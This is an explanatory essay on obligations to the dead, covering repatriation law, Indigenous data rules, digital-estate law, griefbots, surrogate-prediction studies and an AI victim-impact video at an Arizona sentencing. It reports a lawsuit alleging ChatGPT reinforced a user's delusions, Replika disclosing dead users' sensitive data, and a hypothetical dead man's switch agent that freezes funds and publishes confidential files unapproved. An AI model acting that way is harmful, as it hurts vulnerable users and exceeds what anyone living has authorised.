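A different argument bases duties to earlier generations on what they gave up. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard consider a case in which everyone alive agrees to let humanity die out. Some moral theories hold that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and here it seems nobody is wronged, because the living have agreed and the people who might have followed will never exist. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that extinction would wrong the forebears who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

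They model this on a smaller case. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. If Jeff has wronged Michael, the explanation may be what they call the Unfinished Business Account:

1. A person makes a great sacrifice that morality doesn't require.
2. The person reasonably judges that it will enable someone else to achieve a greater good.
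3. If the beneficiary fails to promote that good, the beneficiary wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), rejects the argument. She claims that betraying someone's trust requires a prior agreement, and we have none with our forebears. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund, and they buy a new kitchen, they haven't betrayed me. She also finds it unclear how much of a sacrifice's potential benefit we must realise before the sacrifice counts as worthwhile. She objects, too, that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence.

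Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours did betray a trust, though perhaps with good reason, since giving up the kitchen would have been a sacrifice for them too. They need no cut-off, because a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. How strongly it binds us depends partly on how much our efforts would add and how much we would have to give up. As for the last objection, they do assume that a good life is good for the person who has it. They point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false nuclear alarm, even though many of us would never have been born if there had been a war. But they think we owe the duty to prevent extinction to the people who made the sacrifices, not to future people.

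The answer about degrees is convincing, but the answer about trust makes the argument less useful for the wishes of the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard expect beneficiaries to respond to moral reasons, "not to my wishes, dreams and hopes". Jeff wronged Michael whether or not Michael asked him to stop drinking. Similarly, if Maria's grandmother took great risks to keep the songs alive, her descendants may owe it to her to make sure the songs survive. But that might be a reason to teach them more widely, even though that would break the rule she lived by.

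### People who died wronged

Many of the dead lost their chance to pursue their wishes because somebody murdered, enslaved or robbed them. Stemplowska argues in *Duties to the Dead* that fulfilling those wishes now can lessen the injustice. Her argument doesn't require that people can be harmed after they die. She thinks justice is partly about whether people have a fair opportunity to get what they care about, which often includes what happens after their death. If a thief steals a novelist's manuscript from the publisher, returning it removes an obstacle to publication whether or not the novelist is still alive.

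Her cases also show how much repair is possible. In one, someone murders an activist who was about to give money to a forest fund. Nobody can restore the activist's chance to make the gift, but if she also wanted the forest to have the money, a donation from somebody else would provide part of what she lost. On a stricter understanding of repair, only this kind of direct response counts, while a looser one also includes improving the victim's position in some other way, such as commemorating a victim who wanted to be remembered.

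A living victim could refuse such help. If vandals spoil a fence you are painting, I should ask you before I repair it, because you may want to do it yourself or may have lost interest in it. Stemplowska answers that the dead can no longer change their minds, so their goals remain theirs, although it gets harder to tell what those goals would require as circumstances change. One of her examples is a concert in Warsaw at which musicians were to perform Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" in Hebrew, using a translation begun in the Warsaw Ghetto, where the Germans had banned Jews from performing non-Jewish music.

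Ronald Dworkin would resist the premise about justice, because he thought a government should make people equal in their own circumstances, not in how far the world matches their ideals. Stemplowska replies that many people care more about a cause than about their own comfort, so counting only the comfort would be arbitrary. She doesn't extend this to every wish. A racist's wish for a racist statue gives nobody a duty to build it, and the living usually come first because we can do more for them.

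Stemplowska's argument is about individual victims, but it matters most to groups whose dead suffered a shared injustice. Scarre (2021), in *Do We Have Moral Duties to Past People?*, distinguishes "inherited" duties, which come down to us from forebears' wrongs such as slavery or the theft of land, from "original" duties, such as keeping a promise to someone who has died. Unlike Mbiti's living-dead, victims don't lose their claim as memory fades. Stemplowska sees no reason in principle to favour someone murdered in the twenty-first century over someone murdered in the eleventh, though we will rarely know what the earlier victim wanted.

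### Bones, faces and voices

Communities have won considerable legal authority over the bodies of their dead. Since 1990 the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act has required US museums that receive federal money to return remains to descendants or affiliated tribes on request. Rules in force since January 2024 also require these museums to get consent before exhibiting the remains or allowing research on them.

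The best-known dispute under the act began in 1996, when a skeleton about 8,500 years old was found beside the Columbia River at Kennewick, Washington. Scientists called it Kennewick Man, while five Native American groups called him the Ancient One and asked to rebury him. Eight scientists sued for the right to study the skeleton. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour because it found no adequate evidence linking him to any existing tribe. A 2015 DNA study found that he was more closely related to present-day Native Americans than to anyone else. Congress ordered his return, and the tribes buried him in 2017.

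Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities have rules against using a dead person's name, image or voice during a period of mourning. The family usually decides when the period ends. Australian broadcasters warn viewers before programmes that may include such material, and many ask the family's permission first. After the Yolngu singer Gurrumul Yunupingu died in 2017, newspapers printed only the initial of his first name. His family made an exception to the custom so that a documentary about his life could use his name, face and music, partly because he had approved the film a few days before his death.

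These customs concern who may see or hear something and when, and a computer system can follow them if someone gives it the rule. A photo app that shows a dead man's face on his birthday breaks the rule without anybody choosing to. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and practitioners, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for data of this kind. The network wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. A community may have good reason to withhold a recording that is well suited to sharing under FAIR. CARE isn't law, so a company can ignore it.

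Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. It wanted software that could transcribe its decades of recordings, many of them of elders who had since died. In 2018 it invited Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected about 310 hours of speech in ten days, enough to train its own speech-recognition model. When Lionbridge, an American company, offered to pay for Māori speech data, Te Hiku refused. It regards itself as the data's kaitiaki, or guardian, rather than its owner, and its licence allows others to use the data only for projects that benefit Māori.

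The people who recorded the phrases were alive and had agreed, so the case is only partly about the dead. It shows that a community can build useful AI without giving up control of its recordings. However, OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on audio from the internet, including, by its own count, 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku objected publicly, but its licence gave it no say over audio it hadn't supplied.

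### Treating data like bones

In 2018 Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi proposed that companies treat digital remains roughly as museums treat human remains. Their model was the ethics code of the International Council of Museums, under which museums should respect the beliefs of the communities that remains came from and respond promptly to requests for their return. Öhman and Floridi worried that companies would treat the data of the dead purely as a source of profit.

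That worry has a precedent. *From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade in stolen corpses that supplied medical schools in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A professor in Dublin told his students that they could take a body without breaking any law, but could be hanged for taking so much as a stocking with it. Cunneen and colleagues think the law now leaves a similar gap for the data of the dead, and their proposals include a donor card for data.

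The comparison helps explain why a company shouldn't treat an archive like Maria's as abandoned stock, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do with the archive. The tribes could bury the Ancient One because there was only one of him, whereas a company can return every recording and still keep a copy, or a model it has already trained on them. Unlike a skeleton, digital remains also include material from other people. Half of Maria's letters may be from friends who are still alive.

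It is also not obvious that such data should have the lasting protection that people give to bones. De Baets thinks that duties to dead bodies hardly weaken with time, since people treat even prehistoric skeletons with respect, but that duties concerning a person's reputation and legacy gradually fade. Letters and recordings seem to belong with reputation and legacy. If companies protected them like bones, historians could never read them, and De Baets favours disclosing information about the dead, more strongly as time passes. Museums also tend to consult communities because nobody knows what the individuals wanted, whereas Maria left instructions, some of which were meant to keep her own family out.

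### Spokesmen and dissenters

Somebody living always has to speak for the ancestors, and that person has interests too. An elder who says the ancestors forbade something may be reporting a rule, or may be trying to win a family dispute. Dees argues that anyone enforcing Burke's partnership would have to belong to the present generation and so would have a conflict of interest. De Baets lists possible guardians of the dead, beginning with family and friends, then executors, religious advisers and historians, and finally the state. He adds that guardians often misinterpret the wishes of the dead, sometimes on purpose.

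The same doubt applies to executors and judges, so it doesn't justify ignoring communities in particular. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a rule is older than the dispute, and to be suspicious when one person both announces the rule and profits from it. Five groups with separate governments claimed the Ancient One together, which made the claim harder to dismiss as one leader's ambition. A griefbot of a respected elder would be a poor way to settle such a question, because its answers would depend on whoever chose the material it imitates.

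It is harder to say what a community owes a living member who rejects its rules. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged a membership rule of her tribe in New Mexico. The rule admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but excluded the children of women who did, including hers. The US Supreme Court deferred to the tribe's authority and held that federal courts had no power to hear her claim against it, which left her with no remedy outside the tribe.

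Dees thinks that requiring later generations to follow a tradition would let other people dictate their lives. That seems right about a person's own conduct. Maria's daughter should be free to marry whom she likes and to stop singing the songs. That doesn't mean she may upload the songs, because they belong as much to her aunts and cousins, who couldn't take them back afterwards. A volunteer who disagrees with Te Hiku's licence can record his own voice again and sell that recording, but nobody can release only one member's share of a song.

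If the rule barred the daughter from hearing the songs because she is a woman, the agent would have more reason to let her listen. Maria's instruction forbids only disclosure to outsiders, and playing the songs to the daughter in private would disclose nothing to them. If the daughter wanted the songs released to the public, the agent could keep the recordings closed while the family and the community argued about it, since the delay would not make the songs any worse.

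## Does an AI agent's duty to its user end when the user dies?

An AI agent that keeps Maria's recordings closed while her relatives argue is still acting for her after her death. A human agent would usually have lost the authority to do so when she died. Authority here means permission to act for someone in ways that bind them, such as signing a contract or paying from their account. But a duty, such as keeping a secret, can continue after the authority ends.

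### Why a human agent has to stop

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency from the Restatement, a summary of US law. Under this definition, the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Death ends that control, because Maria can no longer notice a mistake, change her mind or dismiss whoever is acting for her. The money also stops being hers. The executor holds it for her creditors and the people named in her will, so a bookkeeper who kept paying for her magazine subscriptions would be spending their money without asking them.

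The US Supreme Court gave another reason in *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person to act in another's name, and Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that nobody can act validly in the name of a dead man. He allowed an exception for agents who have their own stake in the property, such as a lender who holds it as security for a loan, but Maria's software has no such stake. Many people now sign a "durable" power of attorney, which continues if they lose their mental capacity but still ends when they die.

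The rule is harsh when nobody has heard about the death. In *Smout v. Ilbery* (1842), an English butcher kept supplying meat to a woman whose husband had died abroad five months before the news reached her. The court held that she didn't owe him for that meat, since she had honestly believed her husband was alive. The husband's estate didn't owe him either under the law of the time, so the butcher bore the loss. Under the current Restatement, however, an agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice of the death, and a merchant who still has no notice can usually hold the estate to the bargain. For ten days after a customer's death, US banks may also pay cheques the customer wrote before dying, even if they know about the death, unless someone with a claim to the account objects.

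### An agent that hasn't heard

A personal AI agent is in much the same position as the butcher's customer, except that it may never be told of the death. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that its agent Muse keeps working after people close the app and asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, each user's Muse runs on its own cloud machine, which also stores the credentials for any connected service. If Maria had used Muse, cancelling her phone contract wouldn't have switched it off. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes tasks that start whenever a matching Gmail message arrives, so a condolence email might start one.

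The approval step should stop the most serious actions, because a dead user can't approve anything, unless someone else has the phone. Maria's daughter probably knows the passcode, and if she taps "approve", the agent will treat her answer as Maria's. The people dealing with the agent won't know that Maria has died either. If she had told it to accept any cheaper internet contract, the internet company might agree terms with it three weeks after the funeral, and could then argue that the estate has to pay.

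It is also unclear what would count as giving the agent notice of Maria's death. Suppose the undertaker emails an invoice to her address. A human secretary who read it would have to stop acting for her. The law hasn't settled whether software can have notice, but the developer could at least make the agent pause. Falsely reporting a death would be an easy way to attack someone, so the agent shouldn't give anyone control of the accounts because of an email. It makes sense to require much less evidence for a pause than for a handover, because a mistaken handover could lose Maria her savings, while a mistaken pause would inconvenience her for a few days.

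OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, don't mention death. They make users responsible for what their Dots do, including purchases, and require them to review the agents' actions, monitor their own accounts and report errors promptly. A user who has died can't do any of this. The terms leave open whether the estate is responsible for a purchase made after the death, and whether anyone has to supervise a Dot until an executor is in place.

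The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, had a more useful rule. It required long-running autonomous work to have a shutdown timer or an equivalent, so that the assistant would stop unless the user renewed its permission. With a thirty-day timer, Maria's agent would stop within a month of her death, even if it never learned that she had died. Neither that version nor the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 appears to have a rule for users who have died. The constitution advises Claude to consider pausing for human confirmation before a destructive step, which is good advice if someone is available to confirm.

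### Secrets that outlast the client

In July 1993 Vincent Foster, a lawyer in the Clinton White House, consulted a private lawyer about investigations he expected into the firing of the White House travel staff. The private lawyer took three pages of notes. Foster killed himself nine days later. A prosecutor investigating the firings eventually demanded the notes.

In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that clients may worry about posthumous damage to their reputation, or harm to their friends and family, and that they will say less to a lawyer they expect to talk after they die. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, would have allowed disclosure when there was a compelling need for the information in a criminal case and it was available nowhere else.

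Rehnquist's argument, like Partridge's about wills, depends on the effect on living people, and it extends fairly naturally to AI agents. People tell agents about debts, illnesses and affairs, and would presumably tell them less if they expected their children to read the conversations. But the law gives these conversations no comparable protection. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no legal privilege like the one for conversations with a lawyer.

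Even a lawyer's duty to keep a client's secrets has limits after the client dies. If relatives dispute a will, the lawyer can usually testify about what the client intended. An executor can usually waive attorney-client privilege, and in California the privilege ends once the executor has finished settling the estate. US medical privacy rules protect a patient's records for fifty years after death, but they also let the executor see records needed for the estate. Confidentiality therefore protects the dead mainly from outsiders. Maria wanted to keep her letters from her family, but if her daughter is the executor, the ordinary rules do little to stop her from reading them.

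### Who may read a dead user's accounts

Most US states have adopted a model law on this question, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, or RUFADAA. It ranks the places where a user may have left instructions about disclosure:

1. The user's choice in an online tool comes first, if the company provides one for this purpose. It overrides even the will, provided that the user could change the choice at any time.
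2. If the user made no such choice, a will, trust, power of attorney or other record decides.
3. If the user left no instructions at all, the company's terms of service decide.

When the terms don't settle the matter either, the executor can get most stored files and a list of the dead person's correspondents with the dates of the messages. The executor can read the messages themselves only if the user consented or a court orders it. The law also forbids executors to use their access to impersonate the user. Flanagan and colleagues object that executors get only partial access and that so much depends on the terms, which few people read. They want services to replace shared passwords with formal delegation and to agree on a verifiable signal that someone has died.

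The ranking gives companies a reason to build the online tool, and some have. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users name people who will receive their data after several months of inactivity, or have Google delete the account. GitHub's *Deceased User Policy* lets users of the software-hosting site name a successor for their account. Someone who contacts GitHub about a dead user may have to supply a death certificate and photo identification.

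The law is less certain for conversations with a chatbot. veda.ng, a personal website, argues that chat logs count as the contents of communications, and that a will permitting an executor to read the dead person's Gmail doesn't automatically cover ChatGPT. That seems plausible, but the drafters had messages between people in mind. A court might decide that a conversation with software is more like a private document, which the executor would normally receive without needing the user's consent. Maria's typed instruction about her letters may help her, because it could qualify as an "other record" under the second rule. However, RUFADAA covers who may see her data and doesn't give her agent authority to delete anything.

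Before most states had such a law, families had to go to court. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that federal privacy law didn't forbid Yahoo to release a dead man's emails to the siblings administering his estate. The court did not order Yahoo to release them.

German law starts from the opposite assumption. In 2012 a fifteen-year-old girl died under an underground train in Berlin, and her parents hoped that her Facebook messages would show whether she had killed herself. Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page and refused to let them in. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that her contract with Facebook had passed to her parents as her heirs, as paper letters and diaries do. Facebook then gave them a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020 the court held that the PDF wasn't enough and that Facebook must let them move around the account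 as she had, though not post or write as her.

German law also presumes that an arrangement to handle someone's affairs continues after that person dies. The heirs become the new principals and can end it. Under this rule, Maria's agent would always have a principal who could correct it, starting the day she died. But her heirs could also read everything, including what her friends had told her in confidence. The court accepted this loss of privacy because people who write letters have always run the risk that the recipient's heirs will read them. The comparison is less convincing for an agent, which can also hold a user's medical worries, search history and first drafts, things few people have ever kept with their letters.

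### What happens to the conversations

In *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, OpenAI treats a user's death largely as a billing problem, covering it in a section on recurring charges. Survivors can ask the company to stop the charges and delete the account, even if they have no access to the dead person's email. The article doesn't explain how they could obtain the conversations. Deletion is permanent and normally removes the data within thirty days, but the article warns that advertising campaigns the user set up can keep running, and costing money, after the account is deleted.

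A relative who already has the password may not need to ask the company. When van Kempen and colleagues asked ChatGPT about dead users, it referred formal requests to OpenAI and refused to disclose personal data. But it indicated that anyone with access to the account could delete the chat history without showing that the user had died. Replika disclosed sensitive personal and financial information. A chatbot's answers about its maker's procedures aren't reliable, so these tests are better evidence of what the chatbots will reveal than of what the companies will do.

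Two lawsuits over the same deaths show how much can depend on these records. In August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her. According to the estate's complaint, OpenAI declined to hand over the full chat history (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, 2025). The complaint adds that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement (Dataconomy, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself*, 2025). The estate had only the parts that Soelberg had posted online, which did not discuss killing anyone. One of the estate's lawyers told Courthouse News that he expected the logs to show a wider pattern (*Bank sues OpenAI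 over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

Adams was not the user, so RUFADAA gives her executor, a bank, no claim to the account of her son, Soelberg. His estate has a stronger claim. It filed a separate suit on 29 December 2025, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit in April 2026.

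The reasoning in *Swidler* gives some support for keeping such chats private, because other people in distress might say less to a chatbot if they expected strangers to read their messages later. But Foster's lawyer had nothing to gain by withholding his notes, whereas OpenAI is the defendant and the chats are evidence about its product. A company in this position shouldn't decide whether a dead user's privacy outweighs the need for evidence. A judge can read the records privately and release only the relevant parts.

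### When silence sets the agent off

Old standing tasks raise the question of what Maria would have wanted her agent to do after she died. Some users will have answered it by leaving instructions for their death, often as a dead man's switch, which acts when its owner stops responding. Arguably, an agent should follow such instructions because the user exercised control in advance, as people do when they make a will. Alternatively, the agent could stop and leave everything to the executor, whom a court can question, replace and hold liable.

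The undated advocacy page *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents* argues that an agent should stop when its user dies, using the example of an invented company founder called Alice. Fearing coercion or a lockout, Alice tells her agent to act if she doesn't check in for seven days. She dies unexpectedly, and a week later the agent cuts off her employees' access, moves the company's funds into a frozen account and publishes confidential documents. Customers lose services they depend on, and no living person has approved any of it. The page proposes that a named living person, such as an executor, should have to approve every such action. If there is no such person, the system should go into a safe state and do nothing of consequence.

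The example rather favors the page's argument, since the money and documents belonged to the company and Alice had no right to dispose of them like this even while she was alive. The page also overstates the role of executors. The owner of a US bank account can name someone to receive the balance when the owner dies, and the bank will pay that person on seeing a death certificate, without any executor. But the bank checks that the customer has died, whereas Alice's agent checks only that she has been silent, and someone can sue the bank if it pays the wrong person.

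Alice's silence is poor evidence that she has died, because she might be in hospital, in prison or on a mountain. If she were unconscious and had signed a durable power of attorney, the person she chose should keep managing her affairs, but that person should stop if she were dead. An agent that observes only seven days without a message can't tell which rule applies.

Money is the simpler case. When Alice dies, her own savings belong to her estate, and her creditors have first claim on them. If she had told the agent to send the money to a friend, that instruction would normally fail as a will, and if the agent sends it anyway, the executor may have to sue the friend to get it back. Waiting rarely defeats the purpose of a gift, so the agent should freeze the funds and give the instruction to the executor. It could reasonably keep paying for things that can't wait, such as the server that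 keeps Alice's customers online or the kennel looking after her dog. German law similarly requires even an agent whose authority has ended to deal with urgent matters until the heirs can take over.

Instructions to publish files after the user's death are harder to handle, because the executor may be the person the user feared. If a woman has collected evidence against a violent husband who is also her executor, it does her no good for the agent to send him the files when she dies. Such an instruction may also deter people who threaten the user, but only if they believe the files will come out. If they know the agent will stop and wait for the executor, the user loses that protection while she is still alive.

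People have arranged for their files to be published after their death without leaving the decision to a timer. Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based journalists' organisation, stores material for reporters under threat so that colleagues can continue their work. Rafael Moreno, a Colombian journalist, arranged to share his files with it shortly before gunmen killed him in October 2022, and an international team published the results the following year. The journalists knew that he was dead, checked what he had found and decided what was safe to print. They carried out his wish better than an automatic release of his hard drive would have.

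An AI agent could follow the same pattern by sending the files to a person the user had chosen, who needn't be the executor. *In-Memoriam / Legacy Draft Access for Deceased Users*, a user's proposal on OpenAI's community forum, includes most of what this would require: named recipients, proof of death and a delay of, for example, ninety days. The delay suits farewell letters better than evidence of a crime, which a trusted recipient might need within hours. Sending files too early to one discreet friend is still a much smaller mistake than publishing them too early.

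Maria's private letters need the same kind of arrangement. If her daughter is the executor and the agent hands over the whole archive, it will have broken Maria's confidence while appearing to behave correctly. It could instead turn over the bank records, lock the letters, and tell the executor that they exist and that Maria asked for their deletion. If a creditor claimed that one of the letters recorded a loan, a court could order the agent's provider to produce only that letter.

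## Can an AI tell what a dead person would have wanted?

Maria's instructions don't cover everything. Suppose a speech clinic asks her agent for the recordings in her archive so it can build a synthetic voice for a patient who lost her own to throat cancer. The patient grew up near Maria, and the clinic wants the voice to have the right accent. Maria told the agent not to let any machine imitate her voice, but she was thinking of griefbots and had never heard of such clinics.

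Maria's words are on record, and anyone with access can read them. What she *meant* is less certain. "Imitate" might or might not cover software that removes the hiss from an old tape, but there is evidence to consult, such as what she told her sister when she wrote the instruction. Maria never formed a view about the clinic, so what she *would have said* about it is a different kind of question, and the only one of the three that calls for substituted judgement.

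The question of what a dead person would have wanted may have no answer. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) draws on Joseph Raz's view that people usually have several reasonable options, none of which they are rationally required to choose. If Maria's values left her free to help the clinic or to refuse, a system that picks one option makes a choice she never made. If it then treats its own past choices as evidence about her, it may represent her less accurately every year.

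### How a griefbot is built

Eugenia Kuyda made an early griefbot in 2016 from the text messages of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, describe the range of products that followed, from text chats costing a few dollars to video avatars costing thousands. Most of those that generate new speech involve similar steps:

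1. Someone collects the person's digital remains.
2. They choose a language model, which has learned to write fluently from an enormous amount of other people's text.
3. They adapt it to the person. The simplest way is a prompt that describes the person and quotes a few typical lines. With retrieval, the system searches the archive for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. With fine-tuning, the developers train the model further on the person's own messages, which changes the model itself.
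4. They usually add filters that block certain topics or words.
5. If they want speech or video, they use other models to clone the voice from recordings and animate a photograph.

Some products, such as HereAfter AI and StoryFile, record people answering questions while they are alive. When a relative later asks something, the system selects one of these recordings instead of generating an answer. The recording may not be relevant, but the person did say those words.

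A new sentence written by the model may repeat something in the archive, extend it or have no basis in it, and the user can't tell which by reading it. Retrieval helps if the system also shows the passages it found. But Kozlovski and colleagues point out that even then the user learns only that the answer has some support in the text, not that the person would have given it. A cloned voice can make a guess sound like something the person said, though it adds no information about their opinions.

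### How well relatives predict

When patients can't speak for themselves and have left no instructions, US doctors generally ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. This practice, called substituted judgement, is much older than griefbots. To test how accurate surrogates are, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still answer, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogate to predict the answers.

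Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand made no difference overall.

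Evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's preferences helps surrogates predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study by Sulmasy and colleagues of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, in which surrogates who had had such discussions were considerably more accurate. But research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew* suggests that these discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Some surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences.

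Shalowitz and colleagues also compared surrogates with a crude rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. It uses no information about the patient's character or past. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent.

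Surrogates can also score highly without predicting anything about the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a hypothetical stroke. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly in 192 cases, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right more often.

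Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5 per cent of the time, and they agreed in 96.0 per cent of cases. If surrogates had chosen the drug at random 97.5 per cent of the time, they would have agreed with the patients in about 95.1 per cent of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted only one of those refusals.

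This matters for the dead because the people who most need an accurate prediction are those who would have refused what nearly everybody accepts. A guess based on the average does little harm to people with ordinary wishes.

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material such as a patient's own emails, posts and medical records. They hoped to avoid the objection, made against rules like the one above, that statistics about other people seem a poor reason for treating *this* patient in a particular way. Critics doubt that everyday writing contains the necessary information. Someone can send thousands of emails without mentioning ventilators, and the life-story study found that even a person's life story was an inadequate guide to their choices about dying.

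*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithmic predictors in general. Twenty-one supported the idea, although a common view was that surrogates should still decide how to use the predictions. Some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

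### Tests on living people

Nobody can check a prediction about a dead person by asking them, so all of these studies test predictions about the living. So does the research on "digital twins", which are language models given information about particular people to predict their answers.

In an encouraging early study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans in 2024 and gave the transcripts to a language model. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that the model's simulations reproduced participants' answers to a major social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The simulations gave the right answer about 69 per cent of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers about 81 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent figure is the ratio of the two, which is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency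 but is easy to misread.

Later research tested whether a twin resembles its original more than it resembles people in general. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without personal information.

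*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) helps explain how a twin can look accurate without capturing anything individual. The researchers had models predict people's personality scores from their writing. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that predicts a middling score for everyone will have a small average error, but it will be most wrong about unusual people. Many of the models predicted scores close to the average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but its success was limited. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) similarly concludes that giving a model a richer description of someone doesn't make it faithful to that individual.

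GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable, so these results may understate what is now possible. A better model could infer more from Maria's letters, but it couldn't recover opinions that left no trace in them. The tests also ask about people's present attitudes, which is easier than working out what Maria would have thought in 2050, as her agent may need to do.

### The sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas

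An Arizona court has had to decide how much to rely on words that someone else wrote for a dead man. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a US Army veteran who had got out of his truck at a red light and walked towards Horcasitas's car. A court set aside the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, but a second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

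Judge Todd Lang presided over the sentencing on 1 May 2025. In *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, Martinson (2025) counts nearly 50 written statements on Pelkey's behalf and 10 spoken ones. His sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which a likeness of her brother, with an AI-generated face and voice, addressed the court using a script she had written.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the video as recorded in the appeal court's opinion. Wales had the figure introduce itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI", but also had it call the video a true representation of who he was. It told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

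Lang said he loved the AI and had heard forgiveness in it. He told the family that although they wanted the maximum sentence, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart as you saw it", according to Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona*. He added that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested.

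Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of an appeal within hours. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* reports that Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, saw no major legal or ethical problem at the time, partly because the video was for a judge and not a jury. The state and the family later argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos at sentencings, according to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

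On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the court found that the video wasn't reliable and that the trial court had made a "fundamental error" by allowing and relying on it.

At a Harvard event on 27 October, Wales described how she wrote the script. O'Grady (2026) reported her account the following week in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*. Wales left out anything she wasn't absolutely sure her brother would say. She did not have the avatar forgive Horcasitas or ask for a particular sentence, because she didn't know whether Pelkey would have done either.

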